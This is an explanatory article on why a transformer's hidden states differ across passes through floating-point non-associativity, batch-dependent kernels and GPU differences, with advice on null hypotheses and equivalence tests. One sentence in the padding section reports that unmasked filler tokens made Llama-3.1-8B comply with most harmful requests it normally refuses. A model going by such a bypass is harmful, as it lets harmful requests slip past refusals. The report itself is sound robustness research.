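# Telling floating-point rounding noise from real computation when comparing a transformer's hidden states across passes

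## Why do two passes of the same network give different numbers?

A trained transformer's internal numbers often differ slightly between runs on the same text, even though the network is a fixed mathematical function. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so almost every arithmetic step rounds, and a sum can round differently when its terms are added in a different order. When researchers compare a model's internal numbers across runs, a difference may therefore reflect either a computation the model performs or accumulated rounding error.

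### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model). Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector, making it a running total that researchers call the residual stream. A token's hidden state after a given layer is its vector at that point. The model uses the hidden state after the last layer to compute a score for every possible next token.

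A pass is one run of an input through the network. Text generation has two phases (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-42*). Prefill processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. Decode then produces new tokens one at a time, each step taking the most recent token as input. During attention, a token uses a key vector and a value vector from every earlier token. These vectors do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at each step.

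In a causal transformer, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Two texts that share their first 35 tokens should therefore have equal hidden states at those 35 positions. A text's hidden states should also be the same whether a server processes it alone or alongside other users' requests, and a token's hidden state should be the same whether it is computed in prefill or in decode. On real hardware, the values can differ in the last digits in all of these cases.

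### Floating-point numbers

Computers store the entries of a hidden state in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its significant digits. More mantissa bits give more precision, and more exponent bits give a wider range. Many models run in bf16, which takes half the memory of fp32 and has nearly the same range but much less precision.

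| Format | Total bits | Stored mantissa bits | Unit roundoff (u) | Gap just above 1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 16 | 7 | 0.0039 (2⁻⁸) | 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 16 | 10 | 0.00049 (2⁻¹¹) | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| fp32 | 32 | 23 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ (2⁻²⁴) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp64 | 64 | 52 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ (2⁻⁵³) | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

The gap between two neighbouring numbers in a floating-point format is called one ULP (unit in the last place), and it grows with the size of the numbers. In bf16 the gap is 0.0078 between 1 and 2, twice that between 2 and 4, and 2 between 256 and 512. Rounding to the nearest neighbour moves a number by at most half a gap. Relative to the number itself, the error is at most the unit roundoff u, as long as the number is neither too large nor too small for the format. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give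 Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), 1.00012 becomes exactly 1.0 in both bf16 and fp16, while fp32 keeps it to within 0.00000005.

bf16 can represent a = 256, b = 0.75 and c = 0.75 exactly. Their true sum is 257.5, but from 256 to 512 bf16 can represent only even integers.

- For (a + b) + c, the first step gives 256.75, which rounds to 256. Adding c gives 256.75 again, and the result is 256.
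- For a + (b + c), the first step gives 1.5, which needs no rounding. Adding a gives 257.5, and the result is 258.

The two answers differ by one ULP, about 0.8%, and neither is exact. Floating-point addition is non-associative, which means that moving the brackets can change the sum.

A little algebra shows what the discrepancy depends on. Write each rounded addition as the exact result times (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u. Leaving out products of two δs, the first order of addition yields

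(a + b + c) + (a + b)δ₁ + (a + b + c)δ₂

and the second yields

(a + b + c) + (b + c)δ₃ + (a + b + c)δ₄.

The two orders produce different partial sums, a + b in one and b + c in the other. If large terms cancel, leaving a total much smaller than the partial sums, the discrepancy can be large relative to the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) gives an extreme example. The numbers 1, 0.01, 0.00001 and 0.0000000001, together with their negatives, add up to zero. Horace He summed these eight numbers after each of 10,000 shuffles and got 102 different totals.

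Higher precision makes such disagreements rarer and smaller but doesn't eliminate them. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in different orders gives two different results in bf16 but only one in fp32. The result of their other example, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2, depends on the order in both formats.

Real matrix multiplications lose less precision than a chain of bf16 additions because 16-bit multiplications typically keep the running total in fp32 and round to 16 bits at the end, according to PyTorch's documentation note *Numerical accuracy* (2026). Some GPUs also round a few intermediate totals to 16 bits, which PyTorch permits by default for bf16. When the total stays in fp32, changing the order of the additions alters only its last digits, and the final rounding usually removes the difference but occasionally enlarges it. If one order gives 257.00003 and the other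 256.99997, bf16 stores the first as 258 and the second as 256. Two passes can therefore agree exactly in most entries of a hidden state and differ by a full bf16 ULP in a few, and every later layer starts from those different inputs.

### How a GPU sets the order of addition

Three of a transformer's operations involve reductions, or sums of many terms: matrix multiplication, attention, and normalisation, which rescales a vector by its typical size. A model split across several GPUs also needs a reduction to add up their partial results. Operations that treat each number separately, such as activation functions, have no order of addition to vary, and *DASH* (2026), a paper on reproducible training, classes them as inherently deterministic.

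A GPU performs a reduction with a kernel, a small program that runs on many cores at once. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the reduction order as a tree in which each branching point is one rounded addition. Adding n numbers always takes n − 1 additions, but the longest chain of dependent additions ranges from n − 1, when the kernel adds each term to a single running total, to about log₂ n, when it adds pairs, then pairs of pairs. Each thread first adds the numbers in its own registers, then the 32 threads of a group (a warp) combine their totals, and finally the warps combine theirs through shared memory. Changing the number of threads, or how many numbers each thread adds, can change the tree and therefore the bits of the result.

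*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) explains that on Nvidia's A100 GPU, one step of the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, adds eight products to the running total together, and that software cannot change how this step works. Software arranges everything above that step, and the fastest arrangement depends on the shape of the matrices.

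If a matrix multiplication has 1,024 input rows and 1,024 output columns, an ordinary kernel divides the output into 64 tiles of 128 by 128 and assigns each to one core, which computes every sum in the tile in full. The larger version of the H100 has 132 cores, so about half of them would be idle. A split-K kernel uses the idle cores by splitting the sums too. Several cores each add some of the products in a sum, and a final step adds the partial sums, so the additions are grouped differently.

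Other tokens can affect a row's result by changing the number of rows in the matrix, which is the total number of tokens in the batch during prefill and the number of requests in progress during decode. No row contributes a term to another row's sum, but the library selects the kernel by matrix shape, so extra rows can switch every row to a different tile size, tensor-core instruction or split. PyTorch therefore doesn't guarantee that the first element of a batched product has the same bits as the product of the first elements, or that a sum over a slice of an array equals the corresponding slice of the sum.

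Attention also sums over earlier tokens. To keep all cores busy during decode, kernels often split this sum into pieces too (split-KV), and the number of pieces commonly depends on how much other work is in the batch. The boundary between cached and new tokens can also change how the sum is divided. Thinking Machines give the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles the cache separately. With 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, it needs five blocks, three for the cache and two for the new tokens. If it processes the same 128 tokens together, it needs only four.

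For large models, the number of GPUs can also change the result, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) stress in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training–Inference Mismatch*. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes part of every sum. A communication step called all-reduce then adds the parts, so two GPUs group the terms differently from four. Splitting a model by whole layers avoids this because each sum is computed on a single GPU. Cankaya ran one model this way on one, two and four GPUs and found the outputs unchanged.

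The type of GPU affects the results for two reasons. Libraries select different kernels on different chips, and the chips themselves do arithmetic differently. Generations of tensor cores vary in how many low-order digits they drop before adding, and each generation has its own fast approximations for exponentials and square roots. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications with fp32 arithmetic through Nvidia's cuBLAS library on an A100, an L40S and an H100. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three. In contrast, Cankaya compared separate cards of the same GPU model and found that they agreed exactly.

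Autotuning, in which software times several candidate kernels at run time and keeps the fastest, is a subtler source of differences. Cooper and colleagues repeated an identical search on one device and got a different winner for one of nine matrix shapes, because small timing fluctuations can change which of several similarly fast kernels wins. The same effect can occur in cuDNN's automatic benchmarking, according to PyTorch. Restarting a program on the same machine can therefore change its reduction order, even though each kernel is deterministic.

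In a PyTorch forum thread, *Inconsistent Output for Identical Inputs When Using Linear Projection*, a user ran the first layer of a language model in bf16 on two inputs, of 35 and 41 tokens, whose first 35 tokens were identical. The attention outputs matched exactly over the first 15 positions and began to differ at position 16, which someone unfamiliar with kernels could mistake for an effect of the sixteenth token. A reply said the longer input probably triggers a different algorithm. The boundary at 16 suggests a tile edge, since tensor-core instructions commonly handle 16 rows at a time, but nobody in the thread confirmed this. Another participant reproduced the effect without a language model by projecting 54 random vectors, once alone and once as part of a set of 128. The results differed by up to 0.002, and differences appeared on a CPU as well as on a GPU. With vectors of 128 numbers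 instead of 1,280, the difference was zero.

### Thread timing and batch invariance

A popular explanation is that these differences arise by chance. GPU threads run concurrently and finish in an unpredictable order. If each thread uses an atomic addition instruction to add its partial result to a shared total as soon as that result is ready, the order of the sum varies at random. Yuan and colleagues similarly describe an order "determined by thread scheduling".

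Thinking Machines multiplied the same two 2,048 × 2,048 bf16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit. The multiplication involved both concurrency and floating-point arithmetic, so the two together cannot be enough to produce variation. It did not use atomic addition, in which cores add their partial sums in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines argues that a typical forward pass (the run from input to output) doesn't use it either. There are usually enough rows to keep the cores busy without splitting a sum, and where programmers do split one, they combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

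A second test traced the variation to batch size. Thinking Machines multiplied the first row of a 2,048-row matrix by another matrix, then multiplied the whole matrix and took the first row of the result. The two versions of that row differed by as much as 1,669. The difference is so large because the test matrices contain values up to 1,000, so the calculation sums products of up to a million that mostly cancel. Repeating either calculation still gives exactly the same result each time. The kernels lack batch invariance, the property that an input gives bit-identical results whatever else the GPU processes with it. On a public server, the constantly changing load sets the batch size, which affects the choice of kernel. A user who sends the same prompt twice therefore sees apparent randomness, although the server would reproduce its output exactly if it received the same set of requests again.

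This account also fits Yuan and colleagues' measurements better than their own wording does. They varied the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU, each of which can change the reduction order regardless of thread timing.

Cankaya has since checked the claim independently on unmodified versions of two common inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. Repeated runs gave identical bits when the GPU model, software, number format and division across GPUs were all fixed. Changing the batch size generally altered the results for the first text in the batch, although in decode, adjacent batch sizes such as four and five sometimes gave the same results. In prefill, batch size made no difference for texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, presumably because the library used one kernel for all batch sizes at that length. The content of the other texts in the batch never affected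 the results.

The same study found one real case of run-to-run randomness, in a model with compressed integer weights (the GPTQ format). When Cankaya switched off the usual kernel, vLLM fell back on an older one that uses atomic additions, and repeated runs diverged. Cooper and colleagues describe a classic form of split-K that also merges its parts with atomics, and vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* implies that some add-on weights (LoRA adapters) normally involve them too. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on automatically written kernels, calls unordered atomics "uncommon" in current forward passes, which seems right. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) locates the problem mainly in the backward pass. An experimenter can easily settle the matter by running the identical input twice on the same set-up and comparing the bits.

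An operation's result for a text can depend on the batch size and on the text's position in the batch. Gond and colleagues classify common operations by whether they have each dependence. Matrix multiplication in cuBLAS and the default normalisation kernels change with the batch size, but at a fixed size they treat every row alike. Ring all-reduce depends on both size and position, because it adds the GPUs' partial results in an order that depends on where a number sits in memory.

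It is hard to predict whether two kernels will give identical results. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared attention kernels that differ only in tile width and found that, for one model size, 31 of 32 output log-probabilities changed. In another model, 18 different settings for the feed-forward layers all matched the reference setting to the last bit. They report that nothing in the source code distinguishes the two cases, so the only way to find out is to run both kernels and compare the outputs.

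### What deterministic modes guarantee

Software that advertises determinism may promise any of several things.

| Setting | Same bits despite changes in | Bits may still change with |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's deterministic algorithms | nothing: the call must have the same shape | batch size, text length, software release, platform |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, SGLang's deterministic mode | batch size and the other requests | GPU type, software version, number of GPUs |
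| Kernels of Zhang and colleagues | batch size and number of GPUs | GPU type, software version |
| Kernels of Cooper and colleagues | GPU type, for the linear layers only | attention and normalisation kernels |

PyTorch's deterministic setting offers the weakest of these guarantees and causes the most confusion. It replaces operations that vary from run to run, or raises an error where no replacement exists. Yang and colleagues note that its guarantee covers one release on one platform. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes in tensor shape. The forum user with the 35 and 41 tokens still saw the discrepancy with every available deterministic switch turned on.

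Batch-invariant kernels make the reduction order independent of the batch. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to compile one configuration and use it for every shape. For attention, Thinking Machines fix the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces. They split a cache of 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, where an ordinary kernel might make four of 250. With these kernels, a thousand copies of one request to a large Qwen model all gave the same answer, while the standard kernels had given 80 different answers.

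Deterministic inference is slower, but estimates of the slowdown vary widely. In the original demonstration, a job that took 26 seconds with standard vLLM took 55 seconds in the first deterministic version and 42 after some work on attention. Gond and colleagues measured a 63% loss of peak throughput for that demonstration's matrix kernels. They also found that SGLang's deterministic mode, which applies to a whole batch, cut token generation by 56% when only one request in eleven needed it. In tests by Xin and colleagues, deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per output token as standard mode in SGLang, and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM. The largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, so the upper figures reflect server capacity more than kernel speed.

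Much of this slowdown looks avoidable. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few settings through which the batch influences their selection, which reduces the running time to 1.04–1.17 times the standard. A simpler approach leaves the kernels unchanged and pads each batch to the same shape. *CoRun* (2026) does this, and *BlockLock* (2026) reports an overhead of 5.4–6.9% for fixing the shape in vLLM, where the batch-invariant mode more than doubled the latency. Researchers with an ordinary installation can also use padding, provided that the kernels treat all rows alike. DeepSeek built batch invariance into its V4 models from the start, replacing cuBLAS throughout. For attention, it wrote one kernel that uses a single core per text and another that uses several, and made both add in the same order. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the remaining overhead in decode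 as negligible.

As of late 2026, the two main open serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, both offer batch invariance, but users have to turn it on. LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, announced SGLang's mode in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), within weeks of the Thinking Machines analysis. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the mode works with six attention backends, though one of them, FlashInfer, cannot reuse cached prefixes when the mode is on. vLLM still labels its mode a beta. An earlier version of vLLM's documentation required Nvidia's Hopper or Blackwell chips, but the current version also covers the older Ampere chips and some AMD and Intel hardware.

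Without their deterministic modes, inference engines are not batch-invariant. Xin and colleagues ran up to 26 checks on each engine and model. They changed a request's neighbours, its row in the batch or the share of its prompt that came from the cache, then compared the bits of the first 16 output log-probabilities. Standard SGLang failed 9 of 26 checks with Llama-3.1-70B and 5 with a Qwen model. Standard vLLM failed 19 of 24 with the Llama model and 2 of 23 with the Qwen model. The deterministic modes passed every check.

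### Why reruns do not reveal rounding error

An exact rerun performs the same additions in the same order, so it makes the same rounding errors. In the example above, (256 + 0.75) + 0.75 comes to 256 on every run, which is 1.5 too low. Perfect agreement between reruns shows that a set-up is repeatable, but not how far the hidden states are from their exact values, or how far they would move if a longer text, a larger batch or a cache changed the order of the additions.

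Batch-invariant kernels make rounding errors repeatable but do not remove them. Detent and SGLang's deterministic mode each return the same bits at any load, but they use different kernels, and their answers to the same test questions do not always match.

If an altered pass changes the shape of a matrix, its hidden states can differ from the baseline's through rounding alone, so getting identical results from five baseline reruns does not show that the difference is real. Averaging over reruns does not help either, because the errors are not random draws that cancel out. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) compared single with batched multiplications and found small but consistent discrepancies that were far from independent of one another. To make rounding error visible, the experimenter has to change something that affects only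 the rounding, such as the batch size, the tile size or the number format, and measure how far the hidden states move.

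## Which null hypothesis should a comparison of two passes test?

A null hypothesis is a claim that the measurements may contradict. Choosing one starts with working out, without any measurement, whether the two hidden states would be equal in exact arithmetic, with no rounding. If they would be equal, a difference can only come from rounding or from an error in the set-up. If they would not, the experimenter already knows that rounding doesn't explain the whole difference, so there is no point in testing whether it does.

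### Which pairs are equal in exact arithmetic?

| Pair of hidden states | Equal? | Reason | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact rerun | Yes | Same function, same input | Random operations left on, such as dropout |
| The same input in another batch | Yes | Other texts contribute no terms to this text's sums | Mixture-of-experts layers with a capacity limit |
| Cached and recomputed states | Yes | Earlier tokens' keys and values do not depend on later tokens | Wrong position indices, a compressed cache |
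| A shared prefix with different continuations | Yes, within the prefix | The causal mask hides later tokens | Position encodings that depend on total length |
| First and second copies of a repeated prompt | No | The second copy can attend to the first | None of practical interest |
| Successive passes of a looped block | Not in general | Each pass takes the previous pass's output as its input | A state that the block maps to itself |

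The equality for a shared prefix follows from the causal mask, the rule that a token cannot attend to later tokens. Attention scores every token and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights are exactly zero. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states the consequence formally. Let s be a text of n tokens, and s∘w the same text with one more token w. Then

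Hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾(s∘w) = Hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾(s) for every layer l and every position i ≤ n,

where Hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the hidden state of token i after layer l.

The proof goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on the token and its position. Suppose the states at positions 1 to i agree after some layer. In the next layer, attention at position i combines the same keys and values with the same weights, and the feed-forward network works on each token separately, so the states still agree. Adding a continuation therefore leaves the prefix's states unchanged, so two passes with different continuations must agree on the prefix.

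The argument assumes that nothing else carries information backwards from later tokens, but the total length sometimes does. Many models encode position by rotating each query and key through angles proportional to the token's position (rotary position embedding, or RoPE). *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a dynamic variant that rescales the angles by a factor

s(n) = max(1, n/L₀),

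where n is the current length and L₀ the length used in training. If L₀ is 4,096, a prefix of 3,000 tokens has a factor of 1 when 1,000 tokens follow it and 1.95 when 5,000 do. The angles change for the old tokens too, so the prefix's hidden states really do differ between the two texts.

Batches have a similar exception in mixture-of-experts models, where a layer sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward networks, called experts. Some systems limit how many tokens an expert may take. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the experts that process a token can then depend on the other texts in the batch. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) notes that under some rules for discarding the excess, shuffling the texts can change which tokens an expert drops. In either case, the token goes through a different computation. An experimenter who counts the dropped tokens and finds none can treat the pair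 as equal, because the limit had no effect.

### Three null hypotheses

Three nulls are worth distinguishing.

- Bitwise identity: the two stored states agree in every bit. Rejecting it shows that the passes did not carry out the same rounded operations on the same numbers.
- Rounding only: the two states would be equal in exact arithmetic. Rejecting it shows that something besides rounding separates the passes, provided that the experimenter has not underestimated the noise floor. It does not identify the cause.
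- No difference in behaviour: the difference between the states changes no output of interest by more than a stated tolerance. Rejecting it shows that the difference has consequences for that output, whatever caused it.

A single differing bit is enough to reject the null hypothesis of bitwise identity. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. If each had an independent 1% chance of rounding differently, all of them would agree in roughly one comparison out of 10¹⁸. Whether the bits agree also depends on details of no scientific interest. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) changed only the batch size and compared the hidden states at the last token of each prompt. In fp32, at least 99.9% of the vectors from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B kept the same bits on an A100 GPU. Gemma-3-4B, which ran on an L4, failed the same test, although its vectors typically moved by only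 about 5 × 10⁻⁷ of their length. Khatri could not tell whether the model or the GPU caused the difference. This result is poor evidence that Gemma, unlike the other two models, processes a prompt differently in a larger batch.

Bitwise identity is a useful null hypothesis when the software guarantees it. *DiFR* notes that with batch-invariant kernels and a fixed model, implementation and device, a verifier can rerun the model once and check for exact equality. Even one differing bit then means that something that should have stayed fixed has changed.

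Either the rounding-only null or the behavioural null can be false while the other is true. When Khatri changed the batch size in bf16, the first generated token changed for 2.1% of the texts, even though the passes differed only in rounding. A model can also compute something different and still give the same answer. An experimenter therefore needs two tests to find out whether a difference goes beyond rounding and whether it changes the model's behaviour.

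A test of behaviour must compare outputs example by example. Khatri also trained probes, small classifiers that read a property such as sentiment from a hidden state, and ran each one under other batch sizes and number formats. The change in overall accuracy understated the number of changed predictions by a factor of two to nine. If ten predictions go from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty predictions have changed.

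To test a difference inside the network, the experimenter can copy hidden states from one pass into the other (patching) and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. This method relies on the hidden states carrying everything that later layers use. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by patching hidden states across tasks at every layer and found zero divergence between the patched and original output distributions.

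### Why a repeated prompt needs a different test

Users sometimes give a model the same prompt twice in a row, because each token of the second copy can attend to the whole of the first. If a token's hidden states in the two copies differ by more than rounding error, that doesn't by itself show that the second reading performs useful computation.

A two-token prompt shows why this fails. Repeating A B gives A B A B. In the first attention layer, the first A can attend only to itself, so each attention head returns A's value vector, v_A. The second A can attend to both tokens of the first copy and to itself, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to one. With RoPE, which leaves value vectors unrotated, the head returns

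w₁v_A + w₂v_B + w₃v_A = v_A + w₂(v_B − v_A).

In exact arithmetic, attention gives every visible token a nonzero weight, so the two outputs differ unless A and B happen to have the same value vector. The rounding-only null is therefore false before anyone runs the model. Rejecting it shows only that the test is sensitive enough to detect a difference that the architecture guarantees, however small the p-value. That difference would exist even if the model did not use the second copy to answer.

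A second copy of the prompt can make answers worse. When Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated prompts in full for Qwen2.5-3B in *PARTREP*, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 66.9 to 68.5. The score rose from 84.2 to 87.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but fell from 62.5 to 60.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The copies' hidden states differ on both benchmarks, so a difference alone doesn't show whether the second reading helped or harmed.

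Showing that the second reading helps requires measuring behaviour and using a suitable control. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) compared repeated prompts with single ones in 70 combinations of model and benchmark, with reasoning switched off. Repetition did significantly better in 47 (at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1) and significantly worse in none. As a control, they padded the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated version. This brought no improvement, so extra length alone does not explain the gains.

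Padding without content can still affect a model's output, however. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a blank image between two copies of the question, which improved reasoning in some models that read images. To find out why, they had the model choose an answer using only the inserted block and a short answer cue, with no direct view of the original image or question. Blocks without content raised accuracy by up to 40.9 points over the cue alone. When the researchers also stopped the block from attending to the earlier input, accuracy fell to within 4.6 points of that baseline. The block's hidden states had therefore picked up usable information from the input. This test does not show how much the model relies on those states in ordinary use, when it can also attend to the original input.

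Blocking attention also works for repeated text. The experimenter keeps both copies but prevents the second from attending to the first, then compares the answers with those from the unblocked version, question by question. With RoPE, the blocked version also provides a check on rounding. As *KVBoost* (2026) explains, position affects attention scores under RoPE only through the distance between two tokens, so the model performs the same computation on both copies when the second attends only to itself. The hidden states of the two copies should differ only by rounding, as long as nothing precedes the first copy, not even a start token.

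### Other explanations for a difference

For pairs that should be equal in exact arithmetic, rejecting the rounding-only null is informative, but the cause may be an ordinary mistake. The experimenter has to rule out at least six such mistakes before claiming to have found a new computation.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Filler tokens take part in attention | Replace the filler with other tokens at the same length: the real tokens' states should keep the same bits |
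| Position indices | The distances between tokens differ between the passes | Print the indices of both passes and compare them |
| Attention mask | A token sees later tokens or misses earlier ones | Change one later token at the same length: earlier states should keep the same bits. Print the mask to find missing tokens |
| Tokenisation | The same text becomes different tokens | Compare the two lists of token numbers |
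| Changed dtype | Weights, activations or cache use another number format | Record the format of each, and count infinite and undefined values |
| Implementation bug | One version computes the wrong function | Give each module the same input in both versions and compare the outputs |

The padding and mask checks can require identical bits because they keep every shape the same. The library then selects the same kernels, and a token with a weight of exactly zero adds nothing to a sum. This works only if the kernels give identical results on repeated runs and the model has no expert capacity limits. Removing the padding is also a good test, but it changes the shapes, so the experimenter has to allow for rounding again.

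Padding errors are easy to make. Servers add filler tokens to bring the texts in a batch to equal length. If the attention mask is omitted in Hugging Face's Transformers library, the model treats these tokens as real input, according to *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025). They imitated this error in ten models by putting up to 128 unmasked filler tokens before each prompt. Hidden states moved most in the two Llama 2 models and two small Qwen models, while the Gemma models were much more robust. With 128 filler tokens, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 77.5% of harmful requests, most of which it normally refused.

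The effect of a position error depends on the position encoding. Adding 10 to every index changes nothing in exact arithmetic under plain RoPE, but it does in a model that adds a learned vector for each absolute position. Reusing a key at a new position without rotating it again changes the result in both kinds of model. Sliding-window layers, which attend only to recent tokens, can also cause position mismatches. Qasim and colleagues describe an implementation that counts positions from the start of the window, so recomputing a key with its position in the whole text gives a different key vector but the same value vector. This applies to 29 of the 34 layers in their Gemma model.

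Two mistakes can also occur together. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) joined two separately built caches, and accuracy on a set of questions fell from 84% to 78%. Pustovit attributes the drop to the positions, since both caches started at zero. But the tokens in the second cache had also never attended to those in the first. Building the second cache on top of the first fixed both problems at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop each one caused.

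Tokenisation errors often come from the chat template, the fixed text and special tokens that mark who is speaking. Pustovit compared supplying facts in a prompt with supplying them in a stored cache. Building the cache without the template lowered accuracy by 6.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 5.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Applying the template separately to two parts of a prompt gave Llama a duplicate start token, which lowered its accuracy by another 1.5 points. With identical token sequences, the two methods produced the same text on all 700 questions.

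A noise floor measured in fp16 does not cover the rounding introduced by changing the dtype. In *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (Zhang, 2026), storing a cache as 8-bit integers instead of fp16 left only 16 of 32 generated tokens unchanged. A format with too small a range is worse. When Khatri ran Gemma-3-4B in fp16, its hidden states exceeded the format's largest value, and every entry recorded from the middle of the network onwards was "not a number" (NaN). Checking whether a NaN difference is larger than a threshold always returns false, so an automatic test would find no difference.

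An implementation bug is the hardest of the six to exclude, because its effect can be small and spread through the network. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) looked for bugs in software that trains one model on many GPUs. It compared the software's intermediate results with those of a trusted single-GPU version, and set the threshold by rerunning the trusted version on slightly perturbed inputs. It detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones. In the two cases plotted, the error reached about 100 times bf16's machine epsilon, a constant of the same order as u, while rounding error stayed near one epsilon.

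In one of these cases, the program looked up the wrong word embeddings. The error was largest in the first few layers and later layers removed much of it, so comparing only the final hidden states would have been a weaker test. The software locates a bug by overwriting every module's input with the same numbers in both versions, which stops earlier errors from spreading.

### Testing for equality

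Failing to reject the rounding-only null does not show that two passes are equal. The sample may be too small, the noise floor may be set too high, or the measurement may be too coarse. Even bit-identical hidden states leave some room for doubt, because rounding can erase a small difference.

Zhang's main experiment compared a loaded cache with a fresh computation in Qwen3-4B. All 24 generated tokens matched, and the largest difference between next-token scores was 0.02, which Zhang attributes to floating-point effects. Zhang is probably right but did not measure how large rounding differences normally are in this set-up, and a small real error could produce the same figures.

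An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the passes differ by at least a stated tolerance, and the experimenter claims equivalence only if the data reject that. Suppose the experimenter decides beforehand to tolerate disagreement in fewer than 1% of outputs. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the rate,

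p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Applied to the comparisons by Zhang and Pustovit, none of which found a disagreement, the test gives different verdicts:

| Comparison | Disagreements | Upper bound on the true rate | Equivalent within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Qwen3-4B | 0 of 24 tokens | 11.7% | Not shown |
| Pustovit, Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 200 answers | 1.5% | Not shown |
| Pustovit, Qwen3-8B | 0 of 500 answers | 0.6% | Yes |

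Meeting the 1% tolerance requires at least 299 comparisons without a disagreement. The bound for the 24 tokens is optimistic because tokens from one continuation are not independent. The positive result for Qwen3-8B covers generated answers to questions of the kind Pustovit used. It does not establish that the hidden states are equal, because many different states can produce the same text.

The same approach works for a quantity on a continuous scale. Suppose the logit margin changes between two passes by 0.008, 0.011, 0.009, 0.012, 0.010, 0.009, 0.013 and 0.008 on eight texts, and the tolerance for the average change is 0.05 in either direction. The mean is 0.010, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.0088 to 0.0112, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The whole interval lies within the tolerance, so the passes are equivalent by this measure. The interval also excludes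 zero by a wide margin, so an ordinary test would report a highly significant difference. Both results are correct because the change is consistent across the texts but too small to matter.

Averaging signed changes can hide the effect of rounding when it raises the measured value on some texts and lowers it on others. Changes of +0.3 and −0.3 average to zero, though either could reverse a close choice between two tokens. The experimenter can avoid this by setting the tolerance for the absolute change, or for the share of texts on which the chosen token changes.

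## How much can rounding error grow between the first layer and the last?

One pass through a large model involves billions of rounded operations, and later layers may enlarge or shrink the errors from earlier ones. Rounding error analysis can bound the total in the worst case, but for a deep transformer that bound is far too large to be useful. It can also give a probabilistic estimate, which assumes that the errors are mostly unrelated and partly cancel. For two bf16 passes through 32 layers, this gives a relative difference of roughly 4u, or a little under 2% of the hidden state's norm.

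### The error of one dot product

Matrix multiplication consists of dot products, in which the computer multiplies two lists of n numbers pairwise and adds the results:

s = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ.

Suppose it rounds after every multiplication and every addition, each time introducing a factor of 1 + δ with |δ| ≤ u. The first product goes through its own rounding and then up to n − 1 additions, so the computed value is

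ŝ = x₁y₁(1 + θ₁) + … + xₙyₙ(1 + θₙ),

where each 1 + θᵢ is a product of at most n factors of the form 1 + δ. In the worst case every δ has the largest possible size and the same sign, which gives the classical bound

|θᵢ| ≤ γₙ = nu/(1 − nu), provided that nu < 1.

The relative error of the whole sum is then at most

γₙ × (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|) / |x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ|.

The fraction is the condition number of the sum. It equals 1 when all the terms have the same sign and becomes large when they cancel.

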